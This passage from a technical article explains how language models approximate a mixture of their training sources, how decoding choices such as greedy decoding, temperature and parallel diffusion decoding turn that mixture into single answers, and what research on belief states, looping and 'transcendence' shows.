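Choosing the most likely year can also give an answer that neither historian favours, because 1873 is the most likely year whenever Hale's weight is between one third and two thirds. This choice can be an advantage. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved that if every expert answers every kind of input equally often, sampling from the average of the experts never scores better on average than the best expert. A low temperature turns the average into something close to a vote, which can cancel out the experts' individual mistakes. At a temperature of 0.001, their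 chess models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 played at about 1500.

Greedy decoding from an exact mixture can't produce a text that has zero probability under every source. Each token it picks has positive probability given the tokens before it, so the whole text has positive probability under the mixture, and therefore under at least one source. Producing a text that no source could produce requires a departure from the mixture. For example, a model that has to output one number under squared error gives the mean, which may be a number that no source would give.

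A model can produce unjustifiably confident answers without any such departure. Consider a person whose birthday the model hasn't learned, and treat each possible birthday as a source. If the birthday were 3 July, biographies would give 3 July without hedging, and so on for every other date. A model that can't tell which date is true gives each a weight of about 1/365. Sampling then produces one date, worded as flatly as if a biographer had looked it up. A single source could have written this text, but the date is right about once in 365 attempts. The support argument therefore doesn't rule out fabricated answers of this kind.

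### Comparing networks with the exact mixture

The formula describes an ideal predictor, and several groups have tested how closely trained networks approach it. Much of this work concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without further training. For example, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 rated "Polish" the most probable continuation when its prompt contained the successive lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was".

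Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explain in-context learning with a hidden variable, which they call a concept, that stays fixed throughout a document. In a biography, for example, nationalities tend to follow names. Each example in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept, so that concept's weight approaches 1 as examples accumulate. But prompts jump between unrelated people in a way that ordinary documents don't, and these jumps can mislead the predictor. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal if the evidence within each example outweighs the effect of the jumps.

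To test the idea, they trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With the smallest vocabulary and 64 examples, accuracy was 60% for a transformer with 4 layers, 81% with 12 and 85% with 16, although the two larger models had the same log loss on new text. Examples didn't help when the training text came from a single concept, or when the prompts used concepts that were absent from training. These results fit the theory, but accuracy is an indirect measure of the weights. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

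Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, made a much stricter comparison by using artificial sources for which they could compute the exact mixture. They measured the transformers' extra loss relative to that mixture in bits per token. In one test, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, and the model had to infer which. After four tokens, the extra loss was 0.019 to 0.020 bits for two-layer models and 0.003 to 0.005 bits for four-layer models.

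Harder hidden structure required larger models. In another test, each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values, and the pairing changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, an exact predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per token higher than that of a predictor given the source. The excess was 0.134 to 0.143 bits for two-layer models, slightly more than for a predictor that ignored the pairs, and 0.040 bits for eight-layer models with more training.

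Feder and Urbanke also tested their models on sequences from outside the training family, made by relabelling the symbols so that the learned structure no longer applied. An exact predictor that considers only the old family can never recover from this. In theory, its extra loss stays at 2.237 bits per token, and a transformer's extra loss was 2.309 after 1,024 tokens. This is good evidence that the network's predictions followed the mixture even where the mixture was wrong. However, the models had at most 26 million parameters, and Feder and Urbanke note that similar losses don't prove that a network computes the mixture weights internally.

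A network's predictions don't always reflect only the sources in its training data. Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers on fixed sets of tasks, such as coins or dice-like urns with particular probabilities. Models trained on few tasks generated sequences that reflected those tasks, but models trained on many behaved as if any task of the same general kind were possible, even though considering only the training tasks would have given a lower loss. In a linear regression experiment with eight training tasks, the model's behaviour on a prompt from an unfamiliar task matched neither pattern. The researchers could not tell whether the model or their method of measuring it was responsible.

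D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied how a network could compute the weights in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. In their sequences, each token depended on one of several earlier positions, and hidden proportions determined how often each position was used. The best prediction is a mixture over the positions, but its exact weights have no simple formula. They designed a three-layer transformer that scores how well each position explains each token seen so far, adds up the scores and converts the totals into weights with a softmax. This calculation is one step of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, and they proved that it approximates the best predictor. Transformers trained on the task made similar predictions and developed similar internal patterns.

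### Source weights inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the mixture weights in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and emit tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer who knows the process can keep a list of probabilities for the current state, called a belief state, and update it after every token. The update rule is the one used for Hale and Moss, except that it also accounts for changes in the hidden state.

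With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes, the possible points form a fractal. A linear formula applied to the network's 64 activations reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the formula doesn't produce the expected shape regardless of the data.

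In a second process, different belief states sometimes lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between belief states well ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) but distances between next-token predictions poorly (0.31). The network therefore kept information about the hidden state that was needed only to predict later tokens. These processes had only three to five hidden states, and the experiments didn't test how the network updated the belief states.

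In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined how transformers compute belief states. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism draws on all the earlier tokens at once. In the networks they studied, attention added a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for older ones. This produced a distorted version of the belief states, which the rest of the network brought close to the correct ones.

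A text can have several hidden variables at once, such as its author, topic and date. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, but the networks used about 10 because they tracked each process separately. Separate tracking loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens. When they weren't, the networks still tracked them separately at first, even though this made their early predictions worse, and only later added dimensions for the connections.

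### Evidence from natural text

Nobody knows the true hidden variables of ordinary text, so there is no exact mixture to compare a model's predictions with. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) got around this by adding a known hidden variable. Jerpelea used an existing language model to generate 400,000 short documents, pushing its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring and switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters only on the documents.

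A linear formula identified the active direction from the new model's activations 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer who knew the process fully reached 76.2%, and guessing would give 12.5%. The formula also matched the ideal observer's probabilities moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random, instead of moving to a neighbour, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the direction in the wording rather than from learning how one direction follows another.

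Results for ordinary pretrained models are weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that behave like weights over three or more sources. Of 13 candidate groups, 5 predicted the next token better as a mixture than through any single feature. Only one of these also scored above the random control groups when Levinson altered the activations to change the text. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

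Other experiments have followed how a model's estimates change as its prompt grows. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions roughly matched the curve. When the curve's average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the centre of the predictions moved quickly, but the predictions stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had a model rate the happiness, sadness and other emotions of a story after each sentence. Linear formulas predicted these ratings from activations recorded before the model was asked for them. The model clearly tracks these emotions, but rating a story's happiness isn't the same as assigning probabilities to its possible sources.

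*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) concluded, contrary to Xie and colleagues, that its results falsify the Bayesian hypothesis. It tested the martingale property, which means that the expected change in a Bayesian predictor's estimates, calculated from its own predictions, is zero. For example, at the start of the mill article, "whilst" would raise the weight of Hale from 0.5 to 0.75, while any other word would lower it to about 0.495. Since "whilst" has a 2% chance of appearing there, the expected weight is still 0.5. Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments with language models, and uncertainty that didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

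*Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) suggests that the two sides are studying different situations. The correct Bayesian answer is known in controlled experiments, but it is often unclear for a model trained on varied text. The martingale test illustrates the difficulty. The weights of a fixed hidden variable always satisfy the martingale property under exact updating, but predictions of successive observations need to satisfy it only if the order of the data doesn't matter. Order matters in most writing, so even a perfect predictor of its training text could fail the test on a list of data points. The violations are a serious problem for anyone who wants to do statistics with a language model, but they are weaker evidence about how well the model matches the mixture of sources in its training text.

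## Turning a distribution into one answer

Even a model that has learned the mixture exactly has to give users a single answer. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to two answers, and these are the true chances of each being right. Sampling at temperature 1 gives the first answer in 70% of replies, while greedy decoding gives it every time. Psychologists, who have studied both policies in people and animals for decades, call the first probability matching and the second maximising.

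### The cost of matching

An answer sampled from matched probabilities is right when the draw agrees with the truth. If two possible answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, that happens in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% for always giving the likelier answer.

If the possible answers have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$ and the largest is $p_{\max}$, the accuracy of matching is the sum of the squares, and

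$$\sum_i p_i^2 \le p_{\max}\sum_i p_i = p_{\max}$$

Matching therefore never beats maximising, and ties with it only when all the answers that could be right are equally likely. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* (Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues, 2017) gives the accuracy of matching with two answers as $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely answer. Maximising has accuracy $p$, which is higher by $(1-p)(2p-1)$. This gap is largest at $p = 0.75$, where it is 12.5 percentage points. It can be larger with more answers. If one answer has a probability of 0.5 and hundreds of others share the rest, matching is right about 25% of the time and maximising 50%.

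Temperatures between 0 and 1 give results in between. The table uses the 70/30 case.

| Temperature | Likelier answer given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 70% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 63.8% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 68.7% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 70.0% |

When a model hasn't learned a person's birthday, greedy decoding and sampling are about equally accurate. But greedy decoding gives the same date each time, so a user who repeats the question may think the model knows the date.

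### Matching in people and animals

Brunswik described matching in rats in 1939, and researchers found it in people in experiments in 1951. In the usual task, a participant repeatedly guesses which of two events will happen next. Each outcome is independent of the earlier ones and the odds never change, so the best strategy is to find the more common event and guess it every time.

Many people match probabilities, guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs, instead of always guessing the more likely one. In *To maximize or randomize?*, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) paid 82 volunteers to guess 200 times whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear, with odds of 70 to 30. They found strong evidence of matching, and that participants who had taken classes in probability and statistics randomised more than the others. They also list ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates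 among the animals that match.

Probability matching is less universal than that list suggests. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people and Guinea baboons nearly identical tasks. After 480 trials with two options, 13 of 39 people were maximising. With three options, at probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, 26 of 39 were. The baboons chose the best option more than 95% of the time in both versions by the middle of their much longer experiment. When a wrong choice only meant an extra tap before the reward, most baboons stopped maximising and kept tapping the same part of the screen.

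Saldana and colleagues think that people match probabilities because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, and that they give up sooner when a third option makes the search harder. Feher da Silva and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 young adults and estimated that 85% of them searched for patterns. But the search had only a 6% effect on performance, compared with 19% for continuing to explore both options and 13% for giving recent outcomes too much weight.

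A person can also match probabilities without knowing them. If an event happens 70% of the time, someone who always predicts whatever happened last will predict it 70% of the time. Someone who goes with the majority of the last three outcomes will predict it 78.4% of the time, which is closer to the most accurate strategy of always predicting it. Sampling from a language model at temperature 1 resembles the first strategy, because if the model's distribution exactly matches the mixture of its sources, drawing from it is equivalent to copying one source chosen at random. The cause is different, though, because the model's proportions come from log loss and the developer or user chooses to sample.

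### Why log loss doesn't settle the choice

When an answer is right 70% of the time, log loss gives the best average score to a forecast of 0.7, but it doesn't score the choice of an answer based on that forecast. A user who wants the best chance of a right answer should pick the more likely one. Someone who wants ten different story openings, or a fair picture of what writers say, should sample from the probabilities, which need to be accurate in both cases.

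Acting on the matched proportions is sometimes the best policy. Lo and colleagues describe a model of evolution by Brennan and Lo in which every animal chooses between two actions. In 70% of generations, action $a$ produces three offspring and action $b$ none. In the other 30%, the results are reversed. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a population that always chooses $a$ dies out in the first bad generation. If a share $f$ chooses $a$, the population multiplies by $3f$ in good generations and $3(1-f)$ in bad ones. Its average growth, measured in logarithms, is

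$$0.7\ln(3f) + 0.3\ln\big(3(1-f)\big) = \ln 3 - L(f)$$

where $L(f)$ is the log loss of a forecast that gives the common condition a probability of $f$. Growth is therefore fastest where log loss is lowest, at $f = 0.7$, and the population then multiplies by about 1.63 per generation in the long run. Extinction corresponds to the infinite log loss of a forecaster who was certain and wrong.

Matching makes sense here because the results multiply and every individual shares the same bad luck. A wrong answer to one user's question doesn't usually wipe out the benefit of earlier right ones, so the benefits add rather than multiply, and maximising works better. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* gives two other cases where maximising isn't best. If the odds change over time, it is worth checking the less rewarding option now and then. If an unclaimed reward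 stays available until someone collects it, the best behaviour is close to matching.

### An answer that is nobody's first choice

Choosing the most probable answer gives the best chance of matching an answer drawn at random from the mixture. But such a match is a poor substitute for being right if the right answer depends on the source.

Consider three equally likely sources. Each prefers a different answer, but they have the same second choice.

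| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Source 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Source 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Mixture | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding always outputs D, although it would output A, B or C if applied to any single source. Lowering the temperature also favors D, raising its probability to 0.63 at a temperature of 0.5. Each source gives D 40% of the time, so D is unsupported only in the sense that it is no source's most likely answer.

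For example, A, B and C could be the emergency phone numbers of three countries, and D the American number, 911, which people in all three know from films. Text from each country gives the local number half the time. A user asks for the emergency number without naming a country. The next table compares four ways of answering. The "local number" column shows how often the user gets their own country's number, and the last column shows how often the answer matches a randomly chosen text from that country.

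| Way of answering | Local number | Agrees with a random local text |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (always D) | 0% | 40.0% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| Always A | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Greedy decoding when the prompt names the country | 100% | 50.0% |

Of the answers the model can give without knowing the country, D predicts the text best but is the worst advice. Nothing in the mixture indicates that the local number is correct and 911 is a common mistake.

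Partial knowledge of the country may not help. If the model gives source 1 a weight of $w$, the probability of A is $0.5w$, while D stays at 0.4 whatever the weights are. Greedy decoding switches to A only when $w$ exceeds 0.8. When $w$ is 0.75, there is a 75% chance that A is the user's emergency number, but the model still outputs 911.

The order of the two steps matters. Greedy decoding averages the sources first and then takes the top answer. If each source instead counted as one vote for its top answer, A, B and C would tie and D would get no votes.

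### Diluted choices and loops

A similar calculation may explain why reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes repeat the same sentences under greedy decoding until they reach their length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg et al., 2025) attributes much of this repetition to steps that the model has not learned to tell apart.

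They consider $n$ equally common kinds of situation. In each kind, the training text takes a particular hard action with probability $1-p$, such as the next step of a proof. With probability $p$, it takes an easy action that is the same everywhere, such as restating a known fact. Suppose the model can't distinguish the situations. Its best prediction is then the average target, which gives the easy action a probability of $p$ and each hard action only

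$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

Greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever $n$, the number of indistinguishable situations, is greater than $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is how often the easy action is taken in the training text. If $p$ is 30%, three situations are enough, and if $p$ is 10%, ten are. The model then picks the easy action in all of these situations, although progress is more common in the training text for each one. The easy action also tends to lead back to a similar situation, where the model picks it again.

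The prompt may contain the information needed to choose between answers, but this helps only if the network can use it. A better model can therefore use a variable that is hidden from a weaker one.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on an artificial task adapted from *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*. Each puzzle lists the connections in a small network of numbered points. A start point leads to a hub, five branches leave the hub, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The training examples are walks that move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. The only difficult step is at the hub, where the right branch depends on where the goal is. A model that can't work out the right branch should give each one a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back.

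Under greedy decoding, a transformer with about 85 million parameters often went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.48% of puzzles, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Sampling at higher temperatures ended most of the looping but raised accuracy only to about 20%, because the model still hadn't learned which branch was right. With shorter branches, the model learned which branch to take at the hub, and the loops and nearly all the errors disappeared.

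Sampling helped much more in a variant where the training walks sometimes included wrong branches. At temperature 1, the model reached the goal in about 72% of puzzles, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Random sampling let the model escape the loop but did not correct the probabilities that caused it.

Greedy decoding can also cause loops when the probabilities are almost right. In another version, the training walks chose among the five branches at random and returned to the start after each dead end. A perfect model would give every branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's small errors tended to favour the same branches on each visit, so greedy decoding kept repeating the same choice. Greedy decoding reached the goal 44% of the time, against about 99% with sampling. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour untried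 branches, greedy decoding reached the goal every time.

### Loops in real reasoning models

The same paper measured looping in nine open models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. A response counted as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Several of the models were students, trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger teacher model. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student with 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 30% of its responses, and a student with 7 billion parameters looped in 10%. QwQ-32B, the 32-billion-parameter teacher of OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would not loop much more than the teacher, so the gap suggests errors in learning.

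Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 student looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often got stuck after finding the answer, repeatedly announcing that they were about to present it.

These figures fit the dilution account, but they would also fit other learning errors. Pipis and colleagues examined one problem where the student kept repeating how to sort two letters. They cut its response just before the final loop and had both models continue from there 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with one of the student's. The student had clearly lost probability on the steps that make progress. It is harder to establish whether it had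 spread that probability over confusable alternatives, as the theory requires, because nobody can list all the possible next steps in a real argument.

Each time a model repeats a passage, it also gives a higher probability to repeating it again. In the artificial task, adding looping walks to 0.1% of the training examples was enough to produce this effect. A long run of repetition is therefore poor evidence of how strongly the model favoured the repeated step at the beginning.

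### When the compromise beats its sources

In the chess experiments by Zhang and colleagues, going with the most popular move was an advantage. Their proof that sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best expert takes one line. If $k$ experts are equally likely to answer every input and expert $i$ has an average score of $R_i$, the sampled answers have an average score of

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \le \max_i R_i$$

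Greedy decoding escapes this limit because the top answer of the average isn't an average of the experts' answers.

The researchers trained models of 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. The data gave the moves as text, with no board or list of rules. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program set to three of its weaker levels. Near temperature zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 outplayed those players, but a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not.

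For the first of these models, the low temperature increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average estimated chance of winning after a move rose by only about two percentage points, and much of that gain came from a few positions. This is what you would expect if weak players mostly make reasonable moves but blunder at different moments. Few other players would make the same blunder in the same position, so a low temperature makes the model less likely to choose it.

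Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model did not improve because stronger players are more alike. The players' moves in common positions did become less varied as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player with random mistakes added, while the mistakes that remain at 1500 may be ones most players at that level share. With only three models, this explanation is plausible but untested.

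Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the role of independent errors more directly. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, and created artificial experts who each knew some of them. When an expert didn't know a fact, the program substituted a random wrong one of the same type. They then trained GPT-2 on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

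A correct answer can win with 20% of the votes if the other 80% are scattered over many wrong answers. If all the mistaken experts believed the same falsehood, it would get 80% of the votes and greedy decoding would always choose it. The model would then do worse than any of its experts. The contrast was milder in Krestnikov's maths models, where the correct solution easily beat any single random error but only about tied with a consistent false rule. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people outside a field often share misconceptions, so real errors are rarely independent.

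### When the right answer depends on the source

Experts can be useful even when a simple vote would fail, provided they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If they contribute equally to both subjects, sampling from the mixture also scores 50%. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the cryptographer 90% of the text on cryptography, sampling scores

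$$0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.1 = 82\%$$

This beats both experts at temperature 1. It doesn't contradict the limit proved by Zhang and colleagues, because that limit assumes every expert has the same weight for every input, and here the weights depend on the question. Abreu and colleagues prove that, for two experts, this kind of improvement requires each expert to write relatively more where it is relatively better. In their experiments, models reached high accuracy even when each expert knew only a fraction of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

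The emergency-number question has no such clue. Each local number is correct in one country, but the prompt doesn't say which country the user is in. For any fixed prompt, an answer's accuracy can't exceed the total weight of the sources for which it is correct. If the user is equally likely to be in any of three countries with different numbers, no temperature or voting rule can give the local number more than a third of the time. To improve on that, either the user has to name the country or the model has to ask. Whether a model learns to ask or to abstain depends on how its developers score such replies.

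Whether greedy decoding does better or worse than the sources depends on which answers are correct. Greedy decoding always picks D, so if D were correct for all three sources, it would always be right, while each source would be right 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their theory with an example like this, in which two experts favour different bad moves but both give some probability to the same good one. If A, B and C are each correct for their own source, greedy decoding is always wrong, while each source is right half the time. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

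## Predicting parts of an answer separately

A model that samples one token at a time from the exact mixture of its sources' answers always produces an answer that some source gives, because it predicts each token from the ones already chosen. If it instead chooses several tokens at once, and no choice can affect the others, it can join the first half of one source's answer to the second half of another's and produce an answer that no source gives.

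Suppose a question has three possible answers: New York with probability 0.35, New Delhi with 0.25 and Mexico City with 0.40. To predict the two words separately, a model needs only their marginals, the distribution of each word alone. The first word is "New" with probability 0.60 and "Mexico" with 0.40. The second is "York" with 0.35, "Delhi" with 0.25 and "City" with 0.40. These marginals are exact, but multiplying them gives the following probabilities for the pairs.

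| | York (0.35) | Delhi (0.25) | City (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (0.60) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Mexico (0.40) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The most likely first word is "New" and the most likely second word is "City", so taking the top word in each position gives "New City", which isn't one of the three answers. Sampling the words independently gives an impossible pair 48% of the time (0.24 + 0.14 + 0.10). A model that chose the second word based on the first would avoid this, because "City" never follows "New".

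True statements can combine into a false one in the same way. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training set with three equally common sums, "2 + 2 = 4", "2 + 3 = 5" and "3 + 2 = 5". Each of the first two numbers is 2 with probability 2/3, and the result is 5 with probability 2/3. A model that predicts each number separately therefore gives "2 + 2 = 5" the highest probability, 8/27 or about 30%, which is twice the probability of each correct sum.

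### Total correlation

Total correlation measures how strongly the parts of an answer depend on each other. For parts $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ it is the sum of their separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole answer:

$$C = \sum_i H(Y_i) - H(Y_1,\dots,Y_n)$$

The total correlation is zero only when the parts are independent. In the city example, the first word has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the second has 1.56 bits. The whole answer also has an entropy of 1.56 bits, because the second word determines the first. The total correlation is therefore 0.97 bits.

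Let $p$ be the true distribution of the whole answer and $p_i$ its marginal for part $i$. If a model makes a separate prediction $q_i$ for each part and multiplies them, its divergence from the truth is

$$D\Big(p\,\Big\|\,\prod_i q_i\Big) = C + \sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,q_i)$$

Training can reduce only the last sum, which reaches zero when every marginal is exact. A factorised predictor, which multiplies separate predictions, therefore has a divergence of at least $C$. In the example, its log loss is at least 2.53 bits per answer, while a model that predicts whole pairs can reach 1.56.

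A factorised predictor could avoid impossible pairs by always choosing "New" and then either "York" or "Delhi". But Mexico City is the answer 40% of the time, so this predictor would have infinite log loss. Log loss is therefore lower for the predictor that produces impossible pairs in 48% of samples than for one that never produces any.

The total correlation, $C$ bits, also limits how often this happens. When the marginals are exact, independent sampling gives a possible combination at least $2^{-C}$ of the time. For the cities, this lower bound is 51%, and the actual figure is 52%.

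### From translation to diffusion language models

Machine translation researchers knew this problem before it appeared in chatbots. Most translation networks are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time. Non-autoregressive networks save time by predicting all the words at once. German has several ways to say "thank you", including "Vielen Dank" and "Danke schön", so a network that predicts each word separately can mix them and produce "Danke Dank". *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) credits the bound for one-step generation to a 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues on non-autoregressive networks.

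The same difficulty affects masked diffusion language models, such as the open models LLaDA and Dream. They start with a row of blanks. At each step, the network predicts a distribution for every blank, and a program fills some of them. The network then runs again on the partly filled text. Filling four blanks per step needs only a quarter as many runs as filling one, and this speed is their main attraction.

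In training, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a document and apply log loss to each hidden token. The best prediction for a blank is therefore the probability of each possible token given the visible text, and the output doesn't describe how one blank depends on another. *DAPD* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of ... is ...", with both names blank. "France" may be likely for the first blank and "London" for the second.

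Kang and colleagues extended the bound to generation in several steps. The divergence is at least the sum, over all steps, of the expected total correlation among the tokens filled in each step, given those filled earlier. This bound is zero when each step fills one token, and adding steps never increases it if the tokens are grouped in the best possible way.

### Copying, replacing and shuffling lists

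Kang and colleagues analysed simple operations on lists to see what the bound means in practice. The table shows the figures for a list of ten items, assuming each item is one token, the model's probabilities are exact and the program samples at temperature 1.

| Task | Total correlation | Correct, all at once | Correct, two at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Replace the item at a stated position | 0 | 100% | 100% |
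| Replace one item chosen at random | 1.37 bits | 39% | 81% |
| Shuffle the list | 11.43 bits | 0.04% | 25% |

In the first two tasks, the prompt determines every item, so predicting the items separately is as accurate as predicting them together. Random replacement requires exactly one change, but separate predictions may produce no changes or several. As the list grows, the total correlation approaches 1.44 bits and the chance of success in a single step falls towards $1/e$, or 37%. For shuffling, the total correlation grows without limit because every item must differ from all the others. Even at two items per step, accuracy falls slowly towards zero as the list grows, reaching 8% for a list of 100 items.

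Greedy decoding gives worse results on random replacement. Each of the ten items has a 90% chance of staying, so taking the most likely option at every position returns the original list, which is never a correct answer. A common precaution is to fill only the blanks where the model's top probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, this also fails on random replacement, because all ten positions pass at once. The precaution works for shuffling, where each item starts with a probability of 0.1, so no position passes and the program falls back to filling one blank at a time.

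After fine-tuning on these tasks, LLaDA 1.5 followed the predicted patterns closely. Kang and colleagues then built a benchmark of 17 more realistic tasks. In ten of them, the model edits a queue of customers' names. The researchers first tested LLaDA 1.5 without fine-tuning on queues of three to six people. It copied queues almost perfectly however many tokens it filled per step. When it filled one token at a time, its accuracy was nearly perfect for replacing a random person but below 50% for replacing the person in a stated position. As the number of tokens per step rose, accuracy on stated positions stayed about the same, while accuracy on random replacement fell quickly. Accuracy on shuffling fell even faster, from near-perfect to zero.

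Fine-tuning on the queue tasks helped distinguish errors caused by lack of skill from those caused by parallel decoding, which means filling several blanks in one step. After fine-tuning, the model reached nearly 100% accuracy on every task when it filled one token at a time. It could now also replace the person in a stated position when decoding in parallel. Accuracy on random replacement and shuffling still fell as the model filled more tokens per step, as the bound predicts for any model.

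Having the model write intermediate steps first reduced the damage, because these steps settle part of the answer before the model fills it in. But this took eight times as many output tokens, which cancelled much of the speed gain.

The commercial diffusion model Mercury, from Inception Labs, showed a similar pattern on queues of 5 to 20 people. It reversed them almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling dropped sharply as the queues got longer. Autoregressive models did better at shuffling than at reversing, as you'd expect if any new order counts as a correct shuffle and only one order is a correct reversal. Mercury's code isn't public, so the cause of the drop is inferred from its behaviour, but lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it did worse on the task with more correct answers.

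Ordinary writing is a less extreme case than shuffling. In the same benchmark, LLaDA 1.5 wrote almost entirely grammatical text when it filled in one token at a time. As it decoded more tokens in parallel, its grammar worsened slowly when it paraphrased a given sentence, and much faster when it built a sentence from a few unrelated words. A paraphrase leaves fewer choices open, so the separate predictions are less likely to conflict.

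*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight diffusion models with autoregressive ones on 58 benchmarks. The diffusion models scored lower than autoregressive models of similar size, and the researchers attribute this mainly to parallel decoding. The diffusion models that came closest to the autoregressive scores worked in small blocks, and one of them filled only one token per step. The models also differ in their training, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. The tokens that one large diffusion model most often filled together were line breaks, punctuation and stock phrases, where predicting each token separately does little harm.

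Most language models still generate one token at a time, so errors like "New City" can't explain most of the fabricated answers that people see. A model can invent a birthday, for example, without combining parts of different answers.

### Remedies for parallel decoding

Several methods published in 2026 try to keep the speed while losing less accuracy. DAPD, by Kim and colleagues, avoids filling blanks in the same step if they depend on each other. It estimates dependence from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from one position when computing another. If the attention between two blanks is low, DAPD treats them as safe to fill together. The researchers tested this estimate on artificial sequences of five random digits and four sums of neighbouring digits. A pair of positions with a direct dependence had a higher attention score than a pair without one about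 93% of the time.

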